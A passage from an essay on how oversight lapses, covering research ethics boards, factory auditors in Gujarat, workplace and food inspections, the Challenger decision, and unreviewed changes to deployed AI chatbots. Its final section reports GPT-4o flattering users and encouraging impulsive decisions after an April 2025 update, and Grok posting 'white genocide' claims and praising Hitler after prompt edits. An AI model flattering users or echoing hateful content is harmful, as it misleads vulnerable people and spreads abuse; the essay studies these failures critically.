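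The VA then had ten hospitals with persistently high lapse rates draw up plans to improve. According to *Improving Rates of Lapse in IRB Continuing Reviews*, eight improved markedly, and the other two had not fully carried out their plans. The hospitals thought the most effective steps included tracking expiry dates, warning researchers at least 60 days ahead and stopping all research in a study when its approval lapsed.

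The improvement mostly lasted. *Improving Compliance With Institutional Review Board Continuing Review Requirements* followed the hospitals to 2018 and found that 70 percent of them still had significantly lower rates. Ten comparison hospitals had also had high rates but made no plans, and none of them improved. Both groups were small, and they were not identical, since the comparison hospitals had been above average in two years out of three instead of all three. But the plans very probably worked. If the rates had fallen merely because unusually bad years tend to be followed by better ones, the comparison hospitals should have improved too.

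These figures measure only whether IRBs renewed approvals on time. A hospital could renew every approval on time and still spend only one minute on each.

### Inspecting the committees

Two federal agencies inspect IRBs, FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research that HHS conducts or funds. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) examined their inspections from fiscal 2010 through 2021. FDA completed 1,599, about 133 a year, and each year reached roughly 13 percent of the organisations running IRBs. OHRP completed 88, about seven a year, and each year reached less than 1 percent. It had about 21 staff, only three or four of them in its compliance division.

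OHRP's inspections are much more thorough than FDA's. An FDA inspection covers up to three studies, while OHRP sends eight to ten people to look at 30 to 50 studies and watch the IRB at work. FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4 percent of its inspections, while OHRP found that the IRB had broken the rules in 52 percent of its routine inspections. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the agencies use different thresholds and OHRP completed only 29 routine inspections in 12 years, but part of the difference is probably due to OHRP's more thorough inspections.

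When FDA did issue formal warnings or restrictions, the most common problems were poor minutes of meetings and missing written procedures. An inspector can use good minutes to reconstruct what a committee did, but not to tell whether it protected anyone. Neither agency had ever assessed how well IRBs protect participants, although official bodies had been recommending this since 1998.

Such an assessment would be hard to do. The obvious test would be to randomly assign comparable studies to proceed with or without IRB review, then count the harms. Tsan and Puglisi (2023), in *Protecting human subjects participating in research*, point out that federal rules forbid this, because no study that needs IRB approval may start without it. An IRB is also only one of several protections, so researchers cannot easily isolate its effect. In a survey for RAND's *Profile of Institutional Review Board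 Characteristics Prior to the 2019 Implementation*, IRB members reported being very satisfied with how well they protected participants, but they would also be satisfied if they never learned of the harms they missed.

GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to look for measures of effectiveness and adopt them as appropriate. The agencies held the meetings in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measure, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

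FDA estimated that inspecting every IRB once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times its current number. It now plans to inspect only independent IRBs that often. These committees have no tie to the organisations doing the research, and they review about half of the clinical research that FDA regulates. OHRP reported in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its work on GAO's recommendations.

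### Ending yearly review for low-risk studies

Since January 21, 2019, a revised Common Rule has no longer required continuing review for most minimal-risk research, meaning research that poses no more risk than people meet in daily life or routine medical examinations. The change covers studies that an IRB approved through expedited review, and studies in which researchers have finished treating participants and are only analysing data or collecting results from ordinary medical care. An IRB can still require yearly review for a study it thinks needs it. Research under FDA's rules also still required continuing review because FDA had not adopted the change, according to *Revised Common Rule*, a guide from the University of Tennessee Health Science Center.

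The change is easy to justify. If a researcher is analysing stored medical records, the main risk is a breach of privacy, and a form stating that the analysis continues does little to prevent one. Reviewing these forms also takes time away from studies in which somebody could be seriously hurt. IRB members had been calling many yearly reviews pointless for at least two decades. The case for the change would be stronger if someone had counted how often yearly reviews of low-risk studies led to a change in the study.

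The main worry is that institutions will lose track of which studies are open. At each renewal, the researcher had to report whether the work was continuing, who was doing it and whether anything had gone wrong. Without renewals, a researcher can leave the university or change the study without telling anyone, and the IRB's records will still show an open, approved study.

Some universities have therefore replaced the review with a short yearly check-in. Brown University's *Revised Common Rule* describes check-ins that confirm a study is still going on, remind researchers to report changes and problems, and prompt them to close finished work. This keeps the most useful part of the old paperwork with much less work. But researchers have less reason to answer a check-in than they had to renew their approval, unless the approval depends on an answer.

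*Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) used the VA audits to study what followed. The change greatly reduced the share of audited studies that needed continuing review, from 83 percent in 2016 to 47 percent in 2024. Tsan also looked at five measures of protection. The rate of serious, unexpected harms from research showed no significant trend, and almost no research went ahead without IRB approval in any year. The other three got worse, and Tsan concluded that the revised rule was largely responsible.

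That conclusion is too strong. Rosenfeld (2025), who reviewed the paper, noted that the large percentage increases came from very few incidents, the figures varied greatly from year to year, and the period included the pandemic. The choice of 2016 as the starting year also matters. For each measure, the table below adds the worst year before the revised rule, using the earlier results from Tsan and Puglisi.

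| Measure | Worst year before the revised rule | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent form missing or unsigned | 0.36% (2012) | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Permission to use health data missing | 1.44% (2011) | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| Work continued after approval lapsed | 0.31% (2014) | 0% | 0.13% |

All three rates were higher in an earlier year, under the old rule, than in 2024. For missing consent forms and missing permissions, 2016 was the best year in the series, so almost any later year would look like a decline. The 2024 rate in the last row is based on two studies out of 1,501. It is also hard to see why dropping yearly reviews of low-risk studies would lead researchers to lose consent forms. The revised rule changed the contents of those forms at the same time and required many multi-site studies to use a single IRB, so those changes could have caused any real deterioration.

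The audits do not address the main worry either, because none of the five measures counts studies that an institution has lost track of. The evidence so far shows that the change saved work, but not whether it did harm.

The federal agencies dropped these reviews deliberately and publicly, for named kinds of research and for a stated reason, after seven years of work on the revision. By contrast, when a researcher misses a renewal or a committee approves one without scrutiny, the duty to review remains and someone has failed to carry it out. If the 1998 inspectors were right about how IRBs handled renewals, much of the review that the agencies removed may have been a formality.

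Cutting back review can still be a mistake, and an agency can find out only by measuring the effects. Tsan complained that OHRP never said how to judge whether the revised rule had improved protection. Rosenfeld doubted Tsan's conclusion but agreed that someone should test the claims the agencies had used to justify the change.

### Boards that see the results

An IRB that reads every form carefully can still miss a serious harm, because it usually does not see a trial's results as they accumulate. In many large trials, an independent data and safety monitoring board reviews those results. The board includes experts on the disease, statisticians and often an ethicist. It meets at intervals to compare how patients in each group are doing, while the researchers and patients usually do not know who is getting which treatment. If one group is doing clearly worse, the board can recommend stopping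 the trial.

A board in a trial called APPROVe helped end the sale of Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA had approved in 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, wanted to know whether the drug could also prevent bowel growths that sometimes turn into cancer. The trial randomly assigned 2,586 people who had had such growths to take Vioxx or a placebo for three years.

In the final results, 46 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on placebo. Adjusted for the time each person spent in the trial, the rates were 1.50 events per 100 people a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, a ratio of 1.92 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.11). In September 2004, about two months before the trial was due to end, the board recommended stopping it. Merck did so and withdrew Vioxx from sale worldwide on September 30.

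The IRBs overseeing the trial could hardly have noticed this pattern. The 72 events happened at many hospitals, so each local IRB would have seen a few at most. Heart attacks and strokes are common in older people, and an IRB normally could not tell from a report of one whether the patient was taking Vioxx or a placebo. Every IRB could have reviewed the trial conscientiously each year and still renewed its approval.

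The board could see which group each patient was in and how many people each group contained, so it could compare rates. It also had only one trial to review, and its members knew how to interpret the numbers. That expertise matters because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a treatment has no effect and a board tests for a difference five times at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. Boards therefore usually set stricter thresholds for early checks, or weigh an early difference against other evidence before they act.

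Vioxx is only a partial success for this kind of oversight, because a monitoring board can find a harm only if somebody runs a suitable trial. A trial published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. APPROVe ruled out that explanation by comparing Vioxx with a placebo, but Merck ran it only to test the drug for a new use, and the results came more than five years after approval, when millions of people had already taken Vioxx.

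An IRB can suspend or end its approval of a study, but it often lacks the information to know when it should. A monitoring board has that information but can normally only make a recommendation to the company or agency paying for the trial. In 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General found that boards rarely shared what they learned with IRBs, so IRBs were renewing approvals without the best available evidence. Many smaller studies had no monitoring board, and for those the IRB's yearly review might be the only independent check.

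## Experiments on auditors and studies of inspection

Researchers can test factory audits and workplace inspections with the kind of randomized comparison that federal rules forbid for IRB review. In India, economists changed the audits at about half the factories in a large group, chosen at random, and left the rest unchanged. In California, the state was already picking some workplaces at random for safety inspections. Because assignment was random in both cases, later differences between the groups very probably came from the oversight.

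### Auditors who worked for the factories

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat need the consent of the state's pollution control board to operate. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court decided that the board's inspections were not enough and required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

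Under the scheme's strict rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report. The board could close a plant that submitted no audit. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors risked losing clients if they reported violations and could expect more work if they were known to be lenient. Plants said they paid 24,000 rupees on average, about $480 at the time. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

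The board's staff distrusted the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Manufacturers eventually asked the High Court to scrap the scheme, arguing that the board did nothing with the results. In 2010 the court refused and told the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives of the office", according to Pande (2016), one of the economists who studied the scheme.

### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

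Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the board, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were small or medium-sized textile factories. The economists randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

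| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The economists assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Little or no checking | Engineers repeated 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

The engineers who did the repeat checks came from colleges that never audited these plants. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same outlets. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

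Near the end, the engineers also checked plants in the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors had put 73 percent of the plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors had evidently invented many of the figures. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and may have cleaned up for the day, but that would hardly put so many readings in the same narrow range, and it would not explain how auditors could afford to work at such low prices.

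Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but did not end the practice. Auditors in the reformed system reported 39 percent of dust readings as just under the limit, while the engineers found 14 percent in that range.

Auditors were more honest when the factory could not fire them. Several audit firms worked in both the old and the reformed system at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one. These firms already knew how to do an honest audit, so better training or stricter certification would not have addressed the main problem.

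About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants in the reformed system, by 0.21 standard deviations (standard error, 0.10). A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. Part of the average difference comes from extremely high readings at a few plants under the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped these readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

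The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports probably changed behaviour most at these plants because the board was more likely to act on them. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its electricity cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10 percent of cases where the plant was less than 50 percent over.

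The reform also did not lead more plants to take part. About 30 percent submitted no audit in a given year under either system, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their results don't show how much each contributed. They suspected that some would fail alone. For example, an auditor who got a higher fee but faced no checks could simply keep the money. Weaker evidence suggests that pay for accuracy and repeat checks each mattered. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, but everyone in the group got the new pay at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also became more accurate at ordinary plants after engineers had recently checked one of their clients there.

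### The reform in use

Gujarat removed much of the leverage that companies had over their auditors. The board approved the new design in 2012 and issued revised rules in January 2015, according to 3ie, which funded the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes how, from March 2015, software assigned auditors at random across the state so that neither the auditors nor the board's staff could influence the choice.

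The board still made little use of the reports. India's national auditor, the CAG, checked 26 of them from 2017 to 2019 and published its findings in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report. Only six estimated the total amount of air pollution a plant released, and five of those were wrong because the auditors who had written the reports had not converted the units. The board had not asked these auditors about the missing figures. Some air readings in the reports also disagreed with the board's own inspections and with automatic monitors. The state government replied that the legal limits apply to the concentration of a pollutant, not the total amount.

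The experiment covered mostly textile factories, but these 26 plants included refineries and power stations, so we cannot tell from them whether auditors had gone back to inventing readings. They do suggest that the board was not reading the reports closely, which would limit the benefit of making the reports honest. Its staff had less and less time to read them, because the number of consents the board had granted rose from about 21,000 in 2008 to 73,500 in 2020, and the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018.

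India adopted national rules for environmental auditors in August 2025. The notification by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment but leaves fees and how auditors receive them to later guidelines. An auditor's duties also include audits that a company commissions itself, and it is unclear how random assignment would work for those. Nearly half of the posts at state pollution boards were vacant in early 2025, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

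### Inspecting more often

A regulator could also send its own inspectors more often. The same economists tested this in Gujarat at the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the board doubled the inspection rate for randomly chosen plants. An earlier version of the paper reports that these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation. But their compliance improved only slightly.

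The economists think the extra visits went to the wrong places. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Using a statistical model built from the experiment, the economists estimated that inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the small effect of the random visits comes directly from the experiment. The number of inspections, or even of citations, can therefore double with little change in pollution.

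Random inspections had a larger effect in California. Comparing inspected workplaces with others is usually a poor test of whether safety inspections work, because inspectors tend to go where there has been an accident or a complaint. Such workplaces have more injuries to begin with, and after an unusually bad year their injuries would probably fall even without an inspection. But California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, had picked some workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

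The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs, according to HealthDay's *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs*. The Daily Herald reported that the drop in injuries covered the four years after the inspection. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. They counted workplaces that Cal/OSHA tried but failed to inspect along with those it inspected. This kept the comparison fair, since employers who avoid an inspection may differ from those who let the inspector in, but it probably made the measured effect a little smaller.

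The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so the true benefit was smaller than it looks if inspections led some employers to discourage claims, and larger if they made workers more willing to report injuries. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but this applies results from 409 workplaces in one state to many others. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), written for another randomized trial, relied on the California result as the most rigorous earlier evidence.

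The California and Gujarat results can both be right. The Californian study compared inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not chosen for random inspection, while the Gujarat experiment added visits to a system that already sent inspectors to the plants it suspected most. A first inspection of an ordinary workplace may uncover hazards that are cheap to fix, whereas the board may learn little from a second random visit to a textile mill, and the mill may find it cheaper to keep polluting. The Californian inspections helped at workplaces that nobody had particular reason to suspect, which is a strong argument against treating a lack of complaints as proof of safety.

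### The last inspection of the day

The same inspector may also be stricter at some times than at others. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied thousands of food safety inspections. The number of violations an inspector cited fell by 3.2 percent with each further inspection in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, a restaurant inspected fourth would get about 9 percent fewer citations than if it had been inspected first. Inspectors also cited 5.1 percent fewer violations when an inspection was likely to run past the end of their shift.

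Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance, so a restaurant's result depended partly on conditions at the place inspected before it.

Ibanez and Toffel analysed existing schedules, in which restaurants were not randomly assigned to times of day, so the places inspected late could be cleaner in ways that the statistics did not capture. The pattern is still believable, and a health department could test it cheaply by randomising the order of visits. It also resembles the hurried renewals at the end of IRB meetings.

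Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reported an estimate that better scheduling could prevent 19 million foodborne illnesses in the United States. This estimate is much less certain than the result about citations because it assumes that inspectors everywhere tire in the same way, that restaurants fix what inspectors cite, and that each fix prevents a predictable number of illnesses.

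### Challenger and the acceptance of known faults

An inspector who tires by late afternoon can start fresh the next morning, but inspection can also decline gradually, as a group of careful people gets used to a fault. The best-known account of this is by Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years studying why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that 34 people in three locations held a teleconference the evening before the launch to discuss the cold forecast. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between booster sections. They advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven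 people aboard.

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found from the records that NASA had followed its own procedures. She had expected to find that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, as many people had concluded. Engineers could not watch the seals during a flight, so they examined the boosters afterwards. When they found a problem, they officially acknowledged and studied it, made a repair such as adding heat-resistant putty, and formally accepted the remaining risk, after which the shuttle flew again and returned.

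At the next sign of trouble, engineers compared the seals with what they had accepted last time, when they should have used the original standard. Each step was small and had paperwork to justify it. After several years, NASA was accepting a risk it would have rejected at the start, though nobody had decided to lower the standard. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

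NASA's confidence also rested on very few flights, since Challenger's last launch was only the 25th of the shuttle programme. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster only show that the risk is probably below about 1 in 8. If the danger depends on cold, flights in warm weather are even weaker evidence of safety. NASA had very little evidence that the seals were safe enough to carry people, though it had good evidence that they usually held.

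Social scientists had earlier blamed groupthink, in which members of a close group value agreement too highly to voice doubts, as Astronomy describes. This fits the overconfidence at NASA, but it fits less well with the engineers who openly argued against the launch. Vaughan's own account includes other causes besides normalization. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's site, lists knowledge scattered among separate groups, and secrecy within them. Her explanation also includes pressure to keep to the production schedule.

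Vaughan shows in detail how people who followed the rules arrived at a disastrous decision, but because she chose a case that ended in disaster, she cannot show how often this happens. Engineers routinely accept small departures from a design, usually without harm, and such cases don't attract book-length studies. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck its wing. The investigators' findings were similar to those about Challenger, which makes her account more convincing. But Columbia belonged to the same agency, and Vaughan sat on the investigating board, so the case is not an independent test.

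### How long a scare lasts

An accident should interrupt this drift, at least for a while. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) proposed that organisations alternate between focusing on safety and on other goals. A serious error makes them concentrate on safety at the expense of efficiency or new products, but their attention returns to those goals as the lesson wears off.

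Polidoro and his colleagues developed the idea from the two space shuttle accidents and tested it on 146 drug companies from 1997 to 2004. After a serious drug error, companies ran larger clinical trials and published more about the results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*. Then the effort declined. Polidoro said this happens because the press and public lose interest, new products and cost cuts start to seem more urgent, and a period without another failure convinces people that the problem is solved.

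That last reason is troubling because good safety work can undermine itself. When a company prevents accidents, its managers may conclude that they are spending too much on prevention.

The study gives this idea broader support than the story of one space agency, but it does not prove that the companies forgot anything. Trials and articles are only rough signs of attention to safety. A regulator may have required some of the trials, and a company can reasonably stop running trials once it has answered the question an error raised. To show forgetting, researchers would need to find that companies cut back while the risk was still uncertain or repeated errors they had once known how to prevent.

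The University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) said that the cycle occurs in all industries, a claim that goes well beyond its evidence from drug companies. A later simulation, *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, found that a slow response to one error affects how well an organisation learns in later cycles. The prediction is useful, but a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions and cannot confirm that real organisations behave that way.

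### Reviewers with few and very large cases

Of the possible causes of lapse, leverage has the best support. Duflo and colleagues changed auditors' incentives, and the auditors' reports changed within two years. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, then cut their pollution. The evidence from food inspections gives weaker support to the idea that workload and the end of the working day reduce scrutiny, as FDA staff said of their own follow-up work. The shuttle and drug company studies suggest that people take a run of good results as evidence of safety. None of these studies tested whether reviewers avoid reopening their own decisions.

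The experiments worked partly because there were hundreds of similar factories and workplaces. Many reviewers have only a few cases, each large and unlike the others. This is true of space agencies, the firms that audit the biggest banks and, increasingly, anyone who audits AI developers.

Random assignment is harder with few cases. A draw among three qualified auditors still stops the client from choosing a lenient one, but all three may hope to win other work from the same client. Auditors also need a long time to understand a large company, so changing them every year would waste much of what each one learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such markets. They also consider whether a few large audit firms might stay honest to protect their reputations, but note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable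 without a regulator.

Repeat checks transfer less well. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with the auditor's. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company manages its risks adequately, and it would be hard to base anyone's pay on the difference. A regulator could still recheck the parts that have definite answers, such as whether a test took place and whether the report gives its result correctly. Paying auditors from a central pool is the easiest part to copy, since it works the same way for five companies as for 500.

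It would also be much harder to find out whether any of this helped. Levine and colleagues detected a 9 percent drop in injuries by comparing hundreds of workplaces over several years. With a dozen companies and rare accidents, an effect of that size would be undetectable, and a regulator could abolish a useful inspection and see no difference for years. NASA was in the same position after 24 flights. A regulator can protect itself against drift by writing down in advance which findings would make it stop, and by judging each new problem against that original standard.

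## Changes to AI models after release

An AI company can keep changing a model while offering it under the same name. OpenAI added its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. By then, ChatGPT no longer used the version that OpenAI had tested before the launch.

An approval gate still works if the company reviews each change as it reviewed the original model. It fails when a change seems too small to review or reaches users by a route the review does not cover.

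### What can change under the same name

Further training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual method. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. The model then answers many prompts, and a set of "reward signals" scores each answer, for instance on whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the company gives one signal more weight, the model's manner can change on every subject.

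A company can also change a model's behaviour without further training. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It can add a tool such as web search, which exposes the model to text that no tester has seen. A memory feature carries over details from a user's earlier conversations, so two users may get different answers to the same question. If the company loosens a safety filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers, users may see answers that the model could already have given.

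### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

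OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discouraged it. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

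The update had good test results, but testers had doubts about the model's manner. OpenAI released it because trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so an objection to the model's manner had little formal weight.

OpenAI did not name the people who decided. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but do not identify who made the final decision. They drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times.

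OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result. In that case, OpenAI released the new version even though some of its staff had already found the fault.

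The A/B test was a poor check on flattery, because people who enjoy flattery rate it highly. Four employees said that users in the trial were also more likely to return to the new version daily, so the flattery may even have improved the results. OpenAI also traced the flattery partly to user feedback. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check.

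Users complained as soon as the update came out. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI was monitoring both user feedback and internal signals that weekend, so the internal signals may have contributed, but the complaints were public and hard to miss.

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, had problems too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and those included the restored version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. NASA's engineers had made a similar mistake when they judged damage to the shuttle's seals against the damage they had accepted last time.

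In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. After replacing GPT-4o as the default model in August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Neither figure shows how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis.

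### Whether OpenAI's new rules held

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, because it had released the April update with little explanation.

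Later models did improve. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less flattering and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team that included psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

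A better model could come from better training alone, so it does not show that the new rules worked. The most important promise was to block a release when testers object even though the numbers look good. Outsiders could judge whether OpenAI has kept this promise only if they knew of an update that it delayed or dropped for that reason.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It answers users in public on the social network X, so other people can see its mistakes as they happen. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

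VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation. xAI said that at about 3:15 one morning, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said it already had a review process for such changes, but that the person had circumvented it. It did not name the person or explain how they had done so. One of Grok's replies attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but this is not evidence, because a chatbot has no information about who edited its prompt unless someone provides it.

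xAI announced three fixes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 that accidentally added outdated instructions. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", and another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI concluded from experiments that these instructions had led Grok to repeat the hate speech in the posts around it. The company disabled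 Grok on X after about 16 hours.

xAI's full statement, which *Groks instructies* reposts, also describes its normal tests. Before connecting a new model to Grok on X, staff test the model alone and then the whole product, including the system prompt. But the July update was to software outside the model. xAI did not say whether that update had gone through the same tests. If it had, the tests missed instructions that caused trouble within hours of reaching real users.

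An earlier change to Grok's public prompt may also have been a cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the July 4 weekend, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI made that change deliberately, so if it contributed, the episode was more than a software accident. The timing fits xAI's explanation somewhat better, since the worst posts came hours after the July 7 update and days after the prompt change. But both sets of instructions encouraged the same kind of behavior, and xAI did not publish the experiments that would show how much each contributed.

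xAI deleted the outdated instructions and tested Grok again on simulations of the posts that had set it off. It said that it had also added monitoring systems and new checks before release, but gave no details of either.

### Whether xAI's fixes worked

The fixes from May did poorly in the July failure. Publishing the prompt could not reveal the problem, because the faulty update added instructions after the published text. At least one of those instructions, which told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", had been public before. Newsday quoted it from GitHub in May. But nobody outside xAI could have known that it was active again in July.

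The check against unreviewed edits may have worked as planned, since nobody has shown that an employee bypassed it in July. It was designed to stop people from editing the prompt without review, but this time software changed the instructions. The round-the-clock team should have had a better chance of catching the problem. xAI said staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8, but Grok stayed online until 3:13 that afternoon. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a post in which the company thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find problems quickly.

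xAI then made this part of its written policy. In its risk management framework, xAI (2025) gave public scrutiny of Grok on X as an example of evaluating a model in real use. Public replies do make faults easier to spot, but this method finds a harmful answer only after someone has received it, and it does not cover private conversations.

Within days, xAI changed the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, because the model was searching the web for its own surname and finding the "MechaHitler" joke. It also searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, according to Willison (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish. In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again, over racist posts it had written in response to users' prompts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive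 Posts* (2026). These incidents suggest that the fixes of 2025 did not achieve the wider aim of keeping offensive answers off X, though none of them shows that another employee evaded the review of prompt changes.

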